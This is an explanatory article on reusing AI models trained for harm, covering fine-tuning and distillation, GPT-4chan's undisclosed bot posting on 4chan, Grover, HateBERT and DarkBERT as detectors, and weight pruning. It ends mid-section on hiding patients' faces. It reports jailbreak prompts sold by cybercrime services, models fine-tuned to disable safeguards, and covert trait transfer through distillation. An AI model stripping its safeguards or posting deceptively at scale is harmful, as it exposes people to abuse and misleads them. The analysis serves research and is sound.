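# Reusing AI models built for harm: methods, provenance and whether origin shapes capability

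## What is reused when a model built for harm is reused?

A model built for harm is an AI model trained for a harmful use, or trained on harmful material so that it reproduces that material. Examples include language models that fraudsters use to write phishing messages and image generators that abusers have adapted to produce illegal pictures. People with legitimate aims sometimes want to use such models too. A model trained on a great deal of hate speech might make a good hate-speech filter, and a safety researcher may need a badly behaved model to test a repair on.

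Reusing a model built for harm can mean reusing its design, its learned weights or its outputs. A developer can use any of these in a new system without the others.

### What each form of reuse carries over

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The architecture is the network's design, meaning the number and kind of layers and how they connect. Most leading general-purpose models share one architecture, the transformer. Someone who takes only the architecture of a harmful model and trains it from scratch on other data carries over nothing that the harmful model learned, because what it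 learned is stored in its weights.

Weights, by contrast, hold the results of training. Developers make a general model by pre-training a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is called a base model, as is any model that somebody trains further to make another. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most people start from weights that already exist. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) commercially available in 2025 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

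The usual next step is fine-tuning: further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. If the base model's weights are Φ₀, the fine-tuned model's weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is whatever the new training changed. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, offer a way to measure how much Φ₀ contributes. They take a new task with *n* training examples and find the best performance that anyone can reach by adapting the existing weights. Then they do the same with an identical architecture whose weights are random, and subtract:

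gain(*n*) = best performance from existing weights − best performance from random weights

How much pre-trained weights help depends heavily on the task. Henderson and colleagues trained a small model to infer a person's gender from a short professional biography. Even when it started from random weights, the model exceeded 90% accuracy after ten examples, so pre-training could add almost nothing. The pre-trained weights showed a clear advantage only after the researchers replaced the pronouns. They wanted to reduce this advantage to zero for harmful tasks, but the same comparison can equally measure how much a harmful model's weights help with a beneficial task.

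Inheritance is easy to detect across public models. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of 2,934 language models. Their method pulls the estimate for each model towards those of its parents and children. On some tasks, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored descent. It worked even for models with only ten graded answers. The benchmarks scored answers as right or wrong, so the result is evidence that models inherit capabilities, but it doesn't show whether they also inherit behavioural tendencies.

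Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights. An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that a developer trains while the base model stays frozen. In the widely used version that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, each large table of weights W₀ gains a correction BA, the product of two much thinner tables:

W = W₀ + BA

For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, this cut the file that a developer must store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. A developer can ship the adapter separately, or add it into the main weights and later subtract BA to recover W₀. If the harmful training was done this way and the adapter still exists, the harmful part can be separated from the rest of the model.

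Distillation reuses a model's outputs rather than its weights. A developer collects the outputs of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that behavioural traits can also pass through outputs that seem unrelated to them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher to love owls, have it produce number sequences, and discard any output that refers to owls even subtly. They then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on what remains. They train a control student the same way on sequences from a model without the instruction, so any extra preference for owls in the first student must come from the numbers. For anyone who distils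 a harmful model, checking the outputs for harmful content may therefore not be enough.

Reuse can also mean mapping one network's weights into another, or building a new network from pieces of several others, as *Deep Model Reuse* (Yang, 2026) describes. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, developers also merge models and publish compressed copies of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the descent of 1.86 million models there. One base model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but the study compared only their labels and descriptions, not their weights or behaviour.

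### Four meanings of "origin"

People who say a model has a harmful origin may mean the purpose it was trained for, the data it learned from, the earlier weights it started from, or the people who made it. Often a model's origin is harmful in some of these senses but not others.

In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) took BERT, a general language model, and trained it further on nearly 1.5 million messages from communities that the discussion site Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Judged by this data, the resulting model has a very bad origin, but its starting weights were unremarkable, its makers worked at three European universities, and its purpose was to help detect abuse.

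When criminals sell access to a language model, the underlying model may be one that millions of people use for ordinary work. *Malla* (2024), a study of services that sell language models for cybercrime, covered 14 services and 198 projects and identified only eight underlying language models. It also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, which are wordings that get a model past its safeguards. If a service is just such a prompt placed in front of someone else's model, it has no harmful weights to reuse.

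A model can have more than one maker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across several countries. Any one of the people involved may have introduced the harmful behaviour, and the others may not know about it.

### When only the objective differs

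A drug-discovery experiment published in 2022 changed the purpose of a piece of software and almost nothing else. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had accepted an invitation to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats how someone might misuse its software. The software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and predictive models score each one to guide the search. Normally, a molecule scores higher if the models predict it will act on the target disease and lower if they predict it will be toxic.

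Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues turned the penalty for toxicity in their drug-discovery system into a reward and steered the search towards substances resembling a known nerve agent. In under six hours the system produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new structures. Urbina told Scientific American, for *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the process was no different from the company's earlier searches for medicines. The same people used the same generator and openly available data, but they changed the objective, which is the quantity the system tries to maximise.

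Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. That is a fair objection to treating the experiment as proof of a usable weapon, but it does not affect a narrower point. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, concludes from the case that generators of this kind work the same way whether a property is rewarded or penalised, and that redirecting one is easy.

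The reverse change should work for the same reason. Restoring the penalty turns a system that searches for weapons back into one that searches for drugs. But this case is unusually simple, because the objective was in a scoring step that the researchers could read and edit. When somebody trains a language model on hateful text, the training changes the weights themselves, possibly in millions of small ways, so there is no single setting to change back.

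### Reuse as a return

However, a model built for harm may have started as a general model, which could be used instead. Casper and colleagues say people are increasingly fine-tuning open-weight general models specifically for harmful uses and sharing them. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. GPT-4chan, a language model that wrote hateful forum posts, began as GPT-J, a general open-weight model.

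In such cases a legitimate reuse may restore a function that the weights served before. This weakens the intuition that a harmful model is harmful throughout, since most of what it encodes may come from ordinary pre-training. It also means that anyone proposing the reuse has to explain why they would not start from the base model. One good reason is that the harmful training added something useful. HateBERT recognises abuse better than BERT, which Caselli and colleagues attribute to the material it learned from. Another is that the base model's developer never published it or has withdrawn it. Without one of these reasons, using the harmful version adds risk and has little benefit.

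### Ability and disposition

Whether a harmful origin matters also depends on whether one thinks it changed the model's ability, which is what the model can do, or its disposition, which is what the model tends to do. Researchers who measure AI systems usually call these capabilities and propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines them in much the same words. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation and still produce poor ones because it favours people of a certain age or gender.

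The two also behave differently in the mathematics. A standard model of ability gives the probability of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For dispositions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

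Now θ is the strength of a tendency, A is a scaling factor, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Suppose a system that prefers red must choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can succeed even with a much stronger preference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift the tendencies of models from six families, and found that ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

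The acceptable range therefore depends on the task as well as the model. A tendency to produce insults would ruin a customer-service assistant, but it might do no damage in a component that only sorts messages into abusive and harmless, since it never writes to anyone.

Evidence about what a model can do is weak evidence about how it tends to behave, and vice versa. Casper and colleagues reviewed attempts to make models safer by filtering their data before pre-training. They conclude that removing whole scientific or engineering domains can limit what a model can do, even after later tampering. Filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity, does not give the same lasting protection. The studies they review are few and do not all agree, but they suggest that harmful data may affect knowledge and behavioural tendencies in different ways.

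Disposition is also harder to measure. Romero and colleagues have published tests for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. For each of 8,374 test items, they had an AI rater estimate the range of the tendency that would lead to the right answer. Its estimate matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one step at both ends for 83.2%. These ratings are usable, but much less reliable than marking a sum right or wrong.

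*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that answers every arithmetic question with abuse will score zero in arithmetic, but an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether harmful training destroyed the skill or only stopped the model from showing it.

Experiments can show whether reuse works, provided that they test ability and disposition separately. Whether anyone can trace a model's origin depends on which kind of origin is meant. Lineage tests check whether one model's weights descend from another's, but they cannot establish why somebody trained the model. Whether origin should restrict a model's use is a matter of law and ethics, and the answer depends heavily on which of the four meanings a legal definition uses. For example, HateBERT would fall under a rule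 against models trained on hateful data, but not under one against models with a harmful purpose.

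## What happened to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on hate speech?

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained to write like the users of a notoriously hateful internet forum. The model was publicly available for download for only about four days, but in that time people argued about its possible uses, its dangers, who should have access to it, and whether training on hateful data had made it more truthful.

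### The model and the bots

/pol/, the "politically incorrect" section of the anonymous message board 4chan, is known for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. Kilcher started from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters (weights), and fine-tuned it on a public dataset that academics had collected from /pol/. The dataset holds 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, according to Mellor's (2022) Fortune news report, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*.

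Kilcher then connected the model to bots and let them post on /pol/ without telling its users. The bots posted about 15,000 times in one day and about 30,000 times in all, roughly a tenth of all posts on the board in that period. Users soon noticed something odd, though some suspected a government team. Empty posts eventually exposed the bots. People on /pol/ often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add a picture.

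On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment. He also released the weights, the code for running the model on a server, and a website where people could talk to it, but not the code for the bots. The weights went on Hugging Face, where visitors could also try the model on its page. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the site, a visitor called KCramer described giving the model four harmless tweets and getting offensive text three times. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Four attempts are very few, but nobody disputed that the training had changed the model's disposition, and Kilcher himself called the model "the most horrible model on the internet".

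### The uses Kilcher claimed

Developers usually publish a model with a documentation page called a model card. Kilcher wrote in his card, *GPT-4chan*, posted under the user name ykilcher, that the model was meant to reproduce text like its training data. He also suggested using it to study how people talk in anonymous online communities and to detect toxic text. Boing Boing's *ai text generator trained on 4chan* (2022) quoted this passage on 4 June, so the claims were on the card before most of the criticism arrived.

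The proposed detector compares how probable the same piece of text is under two models. One way to write the comparison is

score(x) = log P(x under GPT-4chan) − log P(x under GPT-J)

A high score means the text is more typical of /pol/ than of the general material GPT-J was trained on. Subtracting GPT-J's figure removes much of the effect of features that make a text probable anywhere, such as common words. The method needs no labelled examples of hate speech, which would make it easy to set up. However, it could also give high scores to harmless text that shares the forum's slang or favourite topics.

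Kilcher wrote that "initial experiments" with this method were promising, but gave no test data, error rates or comparison with existing detectors. He offered no evidence for the other use. In *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (2022), Andrey Kurenkov, a co-founder of the online magazine The Gradient, accepted that the model could help research. He pointed to four earlier projects in which researchers had used AI to generate hate speech, partly to produce more examples for training detectors. None of those projects had released a model trained to generate it. A Californian company, Cynthia Systems, later wrote on Hugging Face that it was exploring a detector based on GPT-4chan, but gave no results. The legitimate uses were plausible, but nobody had shown that the model was good at them.

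### How Hugging Face closed access

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, and a staff member later wrote that the company should have asked him to wait. The company had no content policy that covered the case (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating model marketplaces*). Three days after the release, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay, provided that Kilcher's model card and video warned about its problems and visitors could no longer run it on the site. Delangue thought it was useful to see what such a model could do, and hoped it would help researchers study parts of the web that already end up in other models' training data.

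Other users replied that the weights were more dangerous than the demonstration page, because anyone who had them could generate abuse automatically and in bulk. Hugging Face then quickly released a feature that restricts who can download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. It soon disabled downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Kurenkov, and others had put copies elsewhere.

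In a thread called *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher offered to accept warnings, registration or almost any other condition. Hugging Face's staff said they had wanted to support open research, limit the spread of content that hurts people, and work with the developer. They had first tried to agree on changes with Kilcher, but when time ran out, they decided that the risk of harm outweighed the benefit to research. They later made the block indefinite because they found no licence or access gate that would limit the model to research use.

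That standard would rule out sharing any dangerous model, even with carefully chosen researchers, because no licence or access gate can guarantee what people do with the weights once they have them on their own computers. The block also didn't affect the copies already in circulation, although Hugging Face refused to let Kilcher link to them from the model card.

The company published a more detailed content policy that August. According to Gorwa and Veale, the 2023 version listed a model's origin among the factors staff would consider, along with how developers handled it and how people had used it.

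### The argument about harm

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, saw nothing wrong with building a model from 4chan data and testing it. Oakden-Rayner objected to the free download and to the experiment on /pol/, which had exposed people, probably including many teenagers, to hateful material without their knowledge. Oakden-Rayner argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment and that it showed what others could do with the weights.

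In KCramer's thread, Oakden-Rayner proposed that Hugging Face control access to GPT-4chan, and to any later model that could do comparable harm, much as medicine controls access to certain collections of patient data. Researchers who want that data must register, describe their project and sign an agreement on how they will use it. For one such collection, MIMIC, they must also pass a course in research ethics.

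Kilcher replied by asking for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" from the model's availability. It had to be something people could not already do with GPT-J, the older model GPT-2 or even a list of swear words. He also pointed out that he had not released the bot code and that most websites would block automated posting.

It is reasonable to ask what a release adds to the tools people already have. GPT-4chan wrote fluent abuse, so it saved a would-be harasser the work of training a model. The absence of a documented victim after a few days is weak evidence of safety, particularly when the abuse would be anonymous. Kurenkov compared Kilcher's demand for evidence of harm to releasing a malware toolkit and, days later, calling it harmless because nobody had shown any damage.

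Kilcher's argument that abusers had alternatives also weakens his case for the release. The /pol/ dataset and GPT-J were both public, so a research group that needed such a model could have made one. If the release added little for abusers, it added little for many researchers too. It saved both groups time and money. Only controlled access would have limited that benefit mainly to researchers.

Later that month Percy Liang, an AI researcher at Stanford, helped to organise a public statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. It had 360 signatories by early July, according to the essay *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022). Liang, like Oakden-Rayner, accepted that there are "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to train a model on toxic text. Both objected mainly to what Kilcher did with the model. They saw the hateful origin of its data as a reason to be careful about sharing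 the model.

### Was the model "more truthful"?

Kilcher claimed that GPT-4chan was "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. If the claim were right, training on hateful posts would have improved a useful ability. Delangue had also mentioned the result as one reason to keep the model online.

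The evidence came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to catch "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model makes because people often write them. They asked several versions of the language model GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest replied "You smash a mirror", which isn't false but doesn't answer the question.

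A model can score well on this test even if it has learned few facts. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" always counts. When models wrote their own answers, GPT-J was truthful on 26.8% of the questions, while a much smaller related model with 125 million parameters was truthful on 43.6%. But only 54.3% of the small model's answers were informative, compared with 90.0% of GPT-J's, and fewer were both truthful and informative (10.3% compared with 18.2%). Lin and colleagues also changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those questions, as one would expect if they had learned more facts.

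Kilcher emphasised a multiple-choice version called MC1, in which each question has one true answer and several false ones. The model's choice is the answer to which it gives the highest probability (*No One Size Fits All*, 2026). GPT-4chan scored 22.5%, or about 184 of the 817 questions. Random guessing would score 22.6%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's model Gopher. Humans score about 95%.

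GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3. Kilcher called the improvement significant, but in his model card he used that word for any difference larger than the standard errors, a looser test than scientists normally use.

Models can do worse than chance here because the wrong answers include popular misconceptions. Suppose a question has four possible answers, one of them true and another a common myth. A model that has learned the myth will choose it every time and score zero. If further training weakens that preference until the model chooses at random, its score on such questions will rise to 25%, although it has learned nothing about the subject. Kurenkov thinks this is the most likely explanation for GPT-4chan's result. He predicts that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would raise its score even further, and that experiment would be a simple way to test his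 explanation.

GPT-4chan also scored higher when it wrote its own answers. But irrelevant replies count as truthful, and a model trained on forum posts may well give more of them. Kurenkov adds that the AI model used to mark the answers was probably trained on little text of this kind, so its marks may be unreliable.

Vee thinks Kilcher made a legitimate contribution to research by exposing a weak benchmark. Kurenkov found no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way. Lin and colleagues had already shown the year before that models with less knowledge could score higher. As critics told Kilcher, he could also have made the point without releasing the weights.

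### A later model with the opposite result

In 2026 the developer frzr-labs published Yotsuba, a remake of GPT-4chan. frzr-labs started with Qwen 2.5 7B, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on more than 2 million threads from a cleaned version of the same /pol/ dataset. Hugging Face hosts Yotsuba under conditions close to those Oakden-Rayner proposed. frzr-labs gives the weights only to researchers and safety teams whose credentials it can verify, and forbids them to show the outputs to anyone who has not agreed to see them. But it also invites readers of the model card to try Yotsuba on a separate website.

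The card compares Yotsuba with its base model on a range of tests, including these:

| Test | Subject | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC2) | Common misconceptions | 56.33 | 48.54 | −7.79 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 79.83 | 75.89 | −3.94 |
| Minerva Math | Harder mathematics | 36.30 | 27.78 | −8.52 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 74.25 | 72.44 | −1.81 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 36.28 | 37.50 | +1.22 |

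Yotsuba did worse than its base model on ten of the eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning. It did slightly better on the other, GPQA, but frzr-labs gave no margin of error for that gain.

frzr-labs takes the fall on TruthfulQA to mean that conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at picking out facts. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not account for the losses in mathematics. Broader damage from the extra training could explain both. frzr-labs itself identifies one possible cause: many /pol/ threads are about pictures, but the model received only the text, so it learned from many conversations that made no sense without them.

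The two results are hard to compare directly. Yotsuba's score is for MC2, which allows several true answers and measures how much of the model's probability falls on them:

MC2 = probability given to true answers ÷ probability given to all listed answers

The base models also differ. GPT-J did worse than chance on MC1, so training that made its choices more random would tend to raise its score. Qwen 2.5 already gave more than half of its probability to true answers, so the same change could easily lower its score. The posts may therefore have affected both models in much the same way, though neither developer tested this.

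Each result also comes from a single model, and neither developer reports training a second one on the same amount of harmless text. Without that comparison, the changes could come from the hateful content, the short and messy style of forum posts, or further training of any kind. To separate these causes, researchers need to train several models that differ only in the amount of 4chan data used.

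## How can a generator of harmful content become a detector or a privacy tool?

A model has to encode the properties of what it generates. For example, a language model continuing a forum post must track the post's topic, tone and slang to produce words that fit. The patterns of internal activity that encode such properties are called features or representations, and a developer can often use them to recognise the same kind of material. Kilcher's proposed detector used only the probabilities that GPT-4chan assigns to text. The more common method uses the internal representations and needs some labelled examples.

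### From producing to recognising

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model gives a text x of N tokens the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

To calculate each factor, the model passes the text so far through its layers, which produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The output layer then turns h into a probability for every possible next token. Because good predictions depend on h, training pushes the earlier layers to store useful information about the text in h.

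To make a detector, a developer removes the output layer, keeps the rest, and adds a small new layer that turns h into one probability per label, such as "abusive" and "harmless":

P(label | x) = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are new weights that start at random values, and softmax scales the results to add up to 1. The developer then trains the model on labelled examples, usually letting the old layers change a little too. Because those layers already encode much of the information the new task needs, a few thousand examples may be enough, and sometimes a few hundred.

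A developer who reuses only the architecture loses the benefit of the learned weights. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, using two image classifiers adapted to small groups of related categories. Versions that kept learned weights averaged 82.8% and 85.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% and 75.6% for the same architectures trained from scratch on each group's images. The original classifiers had already learned these categories, so this is close to a best case for reusing weights.

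A developer who distrusts the old weights can instead use the model only to produce training examples for a different model. Experiments with Grover, a fake-news generator, compared this approach with reusing its weights.

### A fake-news generator that detects its own articles

Grover writes a whole news article from details such as a headline, a date and the name of a publication. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built it for defensive research into how propagandists might use such models, which they described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). The danger lay in its abilities, not in its purpose or its training data, which was 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. When Grover rewrote propaganda articles, human raters' average trust in them rose from 2.19 to 2.42 on a three-point scale.

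To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers added a special token at the end of each article and fed the hidden state at that point into a new layer that classified the article as human or machine-written. They trained the detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on 8,000 others. The detector was closely related to the generator, since it started from a copy of Grover saved after 700,000 training steps and the generator was the same model after 800,000.

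The largest Grover classified 92% of the articles correctly when it had to detect its own writing. It had 1.5 billion weights, though, and none of the rival detectors was that big. A fairer comparison uses detectors with about 350 million weights each, all trained on the same articles to detect the largest Grover:

| Starting weights | What they had learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | News articles | 79.5% |
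| GPT-2 | General web pages | 70.1% |
| BERT | General text, then news | 68.0% |
| Guessing | | 50.0% |

The detectors built from GPT-2 and BERT used Grover's outputs but not its weights. Training on those outputs was enough to beat guessing by 18 to 20 percentage points, and starting from Grover's weights added roughly 10 more.

Zellers and colleagues trace much of this advantage to the way Grover chooses words. At each step it picks only from the most probable words, up to a combined probability of, say, 96%. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of falling in the same range, the chance that all the words in a 100-word article do so is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. Human articles therefore nearly always contain a few words that Grover would never have chosen. A detector can use this clue only if it can tell which words those are, and that information is in Grover's weights.

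The detector recognises machine-written text, not false text. If a newspaper used Grover to write accurate match reports, the detector would probably flag them too.

The detector's accuracy also depends on how similar it is to the generator. After training on Grover's articles, it identified 96% of the fake news written by the largest GPT-2, but GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover. When the generator was one size larger than the detector, accuracy fell to about 79%. When trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover, the detector did no better than guessing. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%, so articles from a similar model can partly make up for a shortage of articles from the generator itself.

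All these generators date from 2019. Zellers and colleagues expected that models trained on their own outputs might avoid some of the patterns Grover relied on to detect generated text. Developers now routinely train language models this way, so Grover's 92% accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would detect text from current models. Anyone who builds a detector from one generator should test it on each new generator and expect to need fresh examples.

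### Two models trained on harmful text

DarkBERT, like HateBERT, had harmful training data but no harmful purpose. Its makers wanted a tool for security research. Neither model writes articles, but both learned by predicting hidden words in a text, which still forces a model to encode what the text is like.

Researchers usually score detectors of this kind with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real cases) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector flags):

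F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table compares each model with its base model on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same labelled data.

| Task | Base model | Extra training | Base F1 | New F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | BERT | HateBERT | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Abusive tweets | BERT | HateBERT | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| Hate speech against migrants and women | BERT | HateBERT | 48.0 | 51.6 |
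| Topics of dark-web pages | RoBERTa | DarkBERT | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Sites that leak stolen data | RoBERTa | DarkBERT | 44.3 | 84.1 |
| Important threads on hacking forums | RoBERTa | DarkBERT | 18.7 | 54.2 |

Training on text from banned Reddit communities changed what HateBERT predicts. When Caselli and colleagues had BERT complete "Women are …", its top three predictions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included". HateBERT's top three were all insults. As a detector, HateBERT scored nearly four points higher than BERT on both abusive tweets and hate speech. Its gain on offensive tweets was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so BERT did about as well there without the hateful training.

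The gains did not always carry over to new data. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one set of tweets and tested it on another, and HateBERT beat BERT in four of the six pairings. But HateBERT did worse than BERT in both pairings where the models were fine-tuned on the hate-speech set, in which only hatred of migrants or women counts. It scored 54.3 against BERT's 57.2 on offensive tweets and 55.5 against 59.0 on abusive ones. The sets' different definitions may explain why both models did badly, but not why HateBERT did worse.

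DarkBERT is a language model trained on text from the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with special software such as Tor. Criminals use the dark web for activities such as selling drugs and stolen data. In *DarkBERT*, Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) collected about 6.1 million pages and trained RoBERTa, a general language model, on the English text for a further 15 days. They trained one version on the raw text and another on text with private details such as email addresses masked or removed, and planned to release only the second.

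DarkBERT was only about one point better than RoBERTa at sorting pages by topic. All the models did about equally well on topics such as drugs and gambling, perhaps because such pages are so similar that the unusual language hardly matters.

The other two tasks were harder. Ransomware gangs, who lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, run sites where they name victims and threaten to publish their files. DarkBERT was much better than RoBERTa at spotting these sites among similar pages. It was also much better at finding forum threads that security analysts would want to see, such as offers of stolen company records, but it missed more than half of these threads.

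RoBERTa's scores on these two tasks are suspiciously low. The older BERT scored 70.8 and 28.8, even though RoBERTa had beaten it at sorting pages. The datasets contained only 105 leak-site pages and 249 important threads, so RoBERTa's fine-tuning may have gone wrong with so few examples. DarkBERT beats RoBERTa by about 40 and 35 points. It beats BERT by about 13 and 25 points, which is still a large improvement and a more believable one.

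A test of drug slang compared DarkBERT with a BERT model trained on a Reddit forum about drugs. Each model listed words related to a given drug name. After some further training on drug pages, DarkBERT got 60% of its first ten suggestions right, against 40% for the Reddit model, but over 50 suggestions the Reddit model did better, with 52% against 42%. Jin and colleagues object that the answer key came mainly from the ordinary web and left out dark-web names such as "Tesla". Even so, a model trained on text from an ordinary website performed well against DarkBERT.

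### Which comparison shows that harmful data helped?

Researchers need at least to compare the model with the same base model without the harmful training, as Caselli and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both did. Comparing it with a different detector would mix the effect of the harmful data with differences in size, architecture and earlier training.

A problem remains because the extra training moved BERT towards the language of social media as well as towards abuse, as Caselli and colleagues acknowledge. Only about 17% of the Reddit messages contained a word from their list of offensive terms. Some of the other messages were surely hateful too, but HateBERT must also have learned a good deal about how people write on Reddit generally.

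As with GPT-4chan, the remedy is to train another copy of the base model on the same amount of harmless text, here from ordinary Reddit communities. HateBERT's gain would then split into two parts:

total gain = (ordinary-Reddit model − BERT) + (HateBERT − ordinary-Reddit model)

Only the second part is evidence that hateful material helps. If that part were close to zero, a developer could build an equally good detector without collecting any hate speech for this stage of training. Caselli and colleagues did not train such a model, so their results show that the extra training helped, but not whether the hateful content did.

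For DarkBERT, a similar control could use forum posts and shop pages from the ordinary web. The split would be less clean, since a site that publishes stolen data has no close harmless equivalent. It is unclear whether Grover's weights helped because they belonged to the generator or because they held knowledge of news. Extra training on news did not make BERT outperform GPT-2, which suggests that the link with the generator mattered. A separately trained news model with Grover's architecture would be a better test.

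### Keeping only the weights a task needs

A developer may want only one of a model's abilities. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fire alarm that relies on an image service with about 20,000 categories but only needs to detect whether a picture shows a fire. Their tool, SEAM, searches a trained model for the weights that matter to the new task and sets the rest to zero.

SEAM gives each weight a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) and adds a new output layer. It then looks for the mask and output layer that minimise

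error on the new task + α × share of weights kept

where α sets how strongly the search favours a smaller model. A model with L weights has 2^L possible masks, far too many to try one by one. SEAM therefore gives every weight a relevance score, keeps those with scores above zero, and adjusts the scores step by step in whichever direction reduces the total. The search does not alter the weights it keeps.

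In tests on image classifiers, SEAM removed about 90% of the weights on average. The smaller models were also 5.9 percentage points more accurate than the originals on their narrower tasks.

Qi and colleagues then examined whether a new model inherits defects from the model it was built from. Attackers can make tiny changes to an image that cause a particular public model to misclassify it, and models fine-tuned from that one will often misclassify it too. The researchers adapted two public image classifiers to five new tasks, including recognising bird species and flowers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the new models misclassified 73% of the altered images on average. When the researchers ran SEAM before fine-tuning, removing about half the weights, the new models misclassified 16%. Accuracy on normal images fell by only about one percentage point.

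Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, provides part of this benefit with less effort. It cut the rate for ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller classifier from 79% to 44%. SEAM still did better, at 19% without dropout and 12% with it.

These results do not prove that SEAM can clean a model built for harm. The defects were weaknesses to altered images, not hateful or deceptive tendencies, and Qi and colleagues tested only one family of image networks. In a language model trained on abuse, the weights that help it recognise an insult may also help it write one, in which case a search for useful weights would keep them. Even if the finished system only output labels, it might produce abuse again if someone later attached a text-producing output layer.

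### Hiding patients' faces

Face swapping is notorious for its use in fake pornography and impersonation, but medical researchers want to use it to protect patients' privacy. They would like to share videos of patients to train doctors and diagnostic software without revealing who the patients are. Blurring a patient's face hides their identity but may also hide their symptoms.

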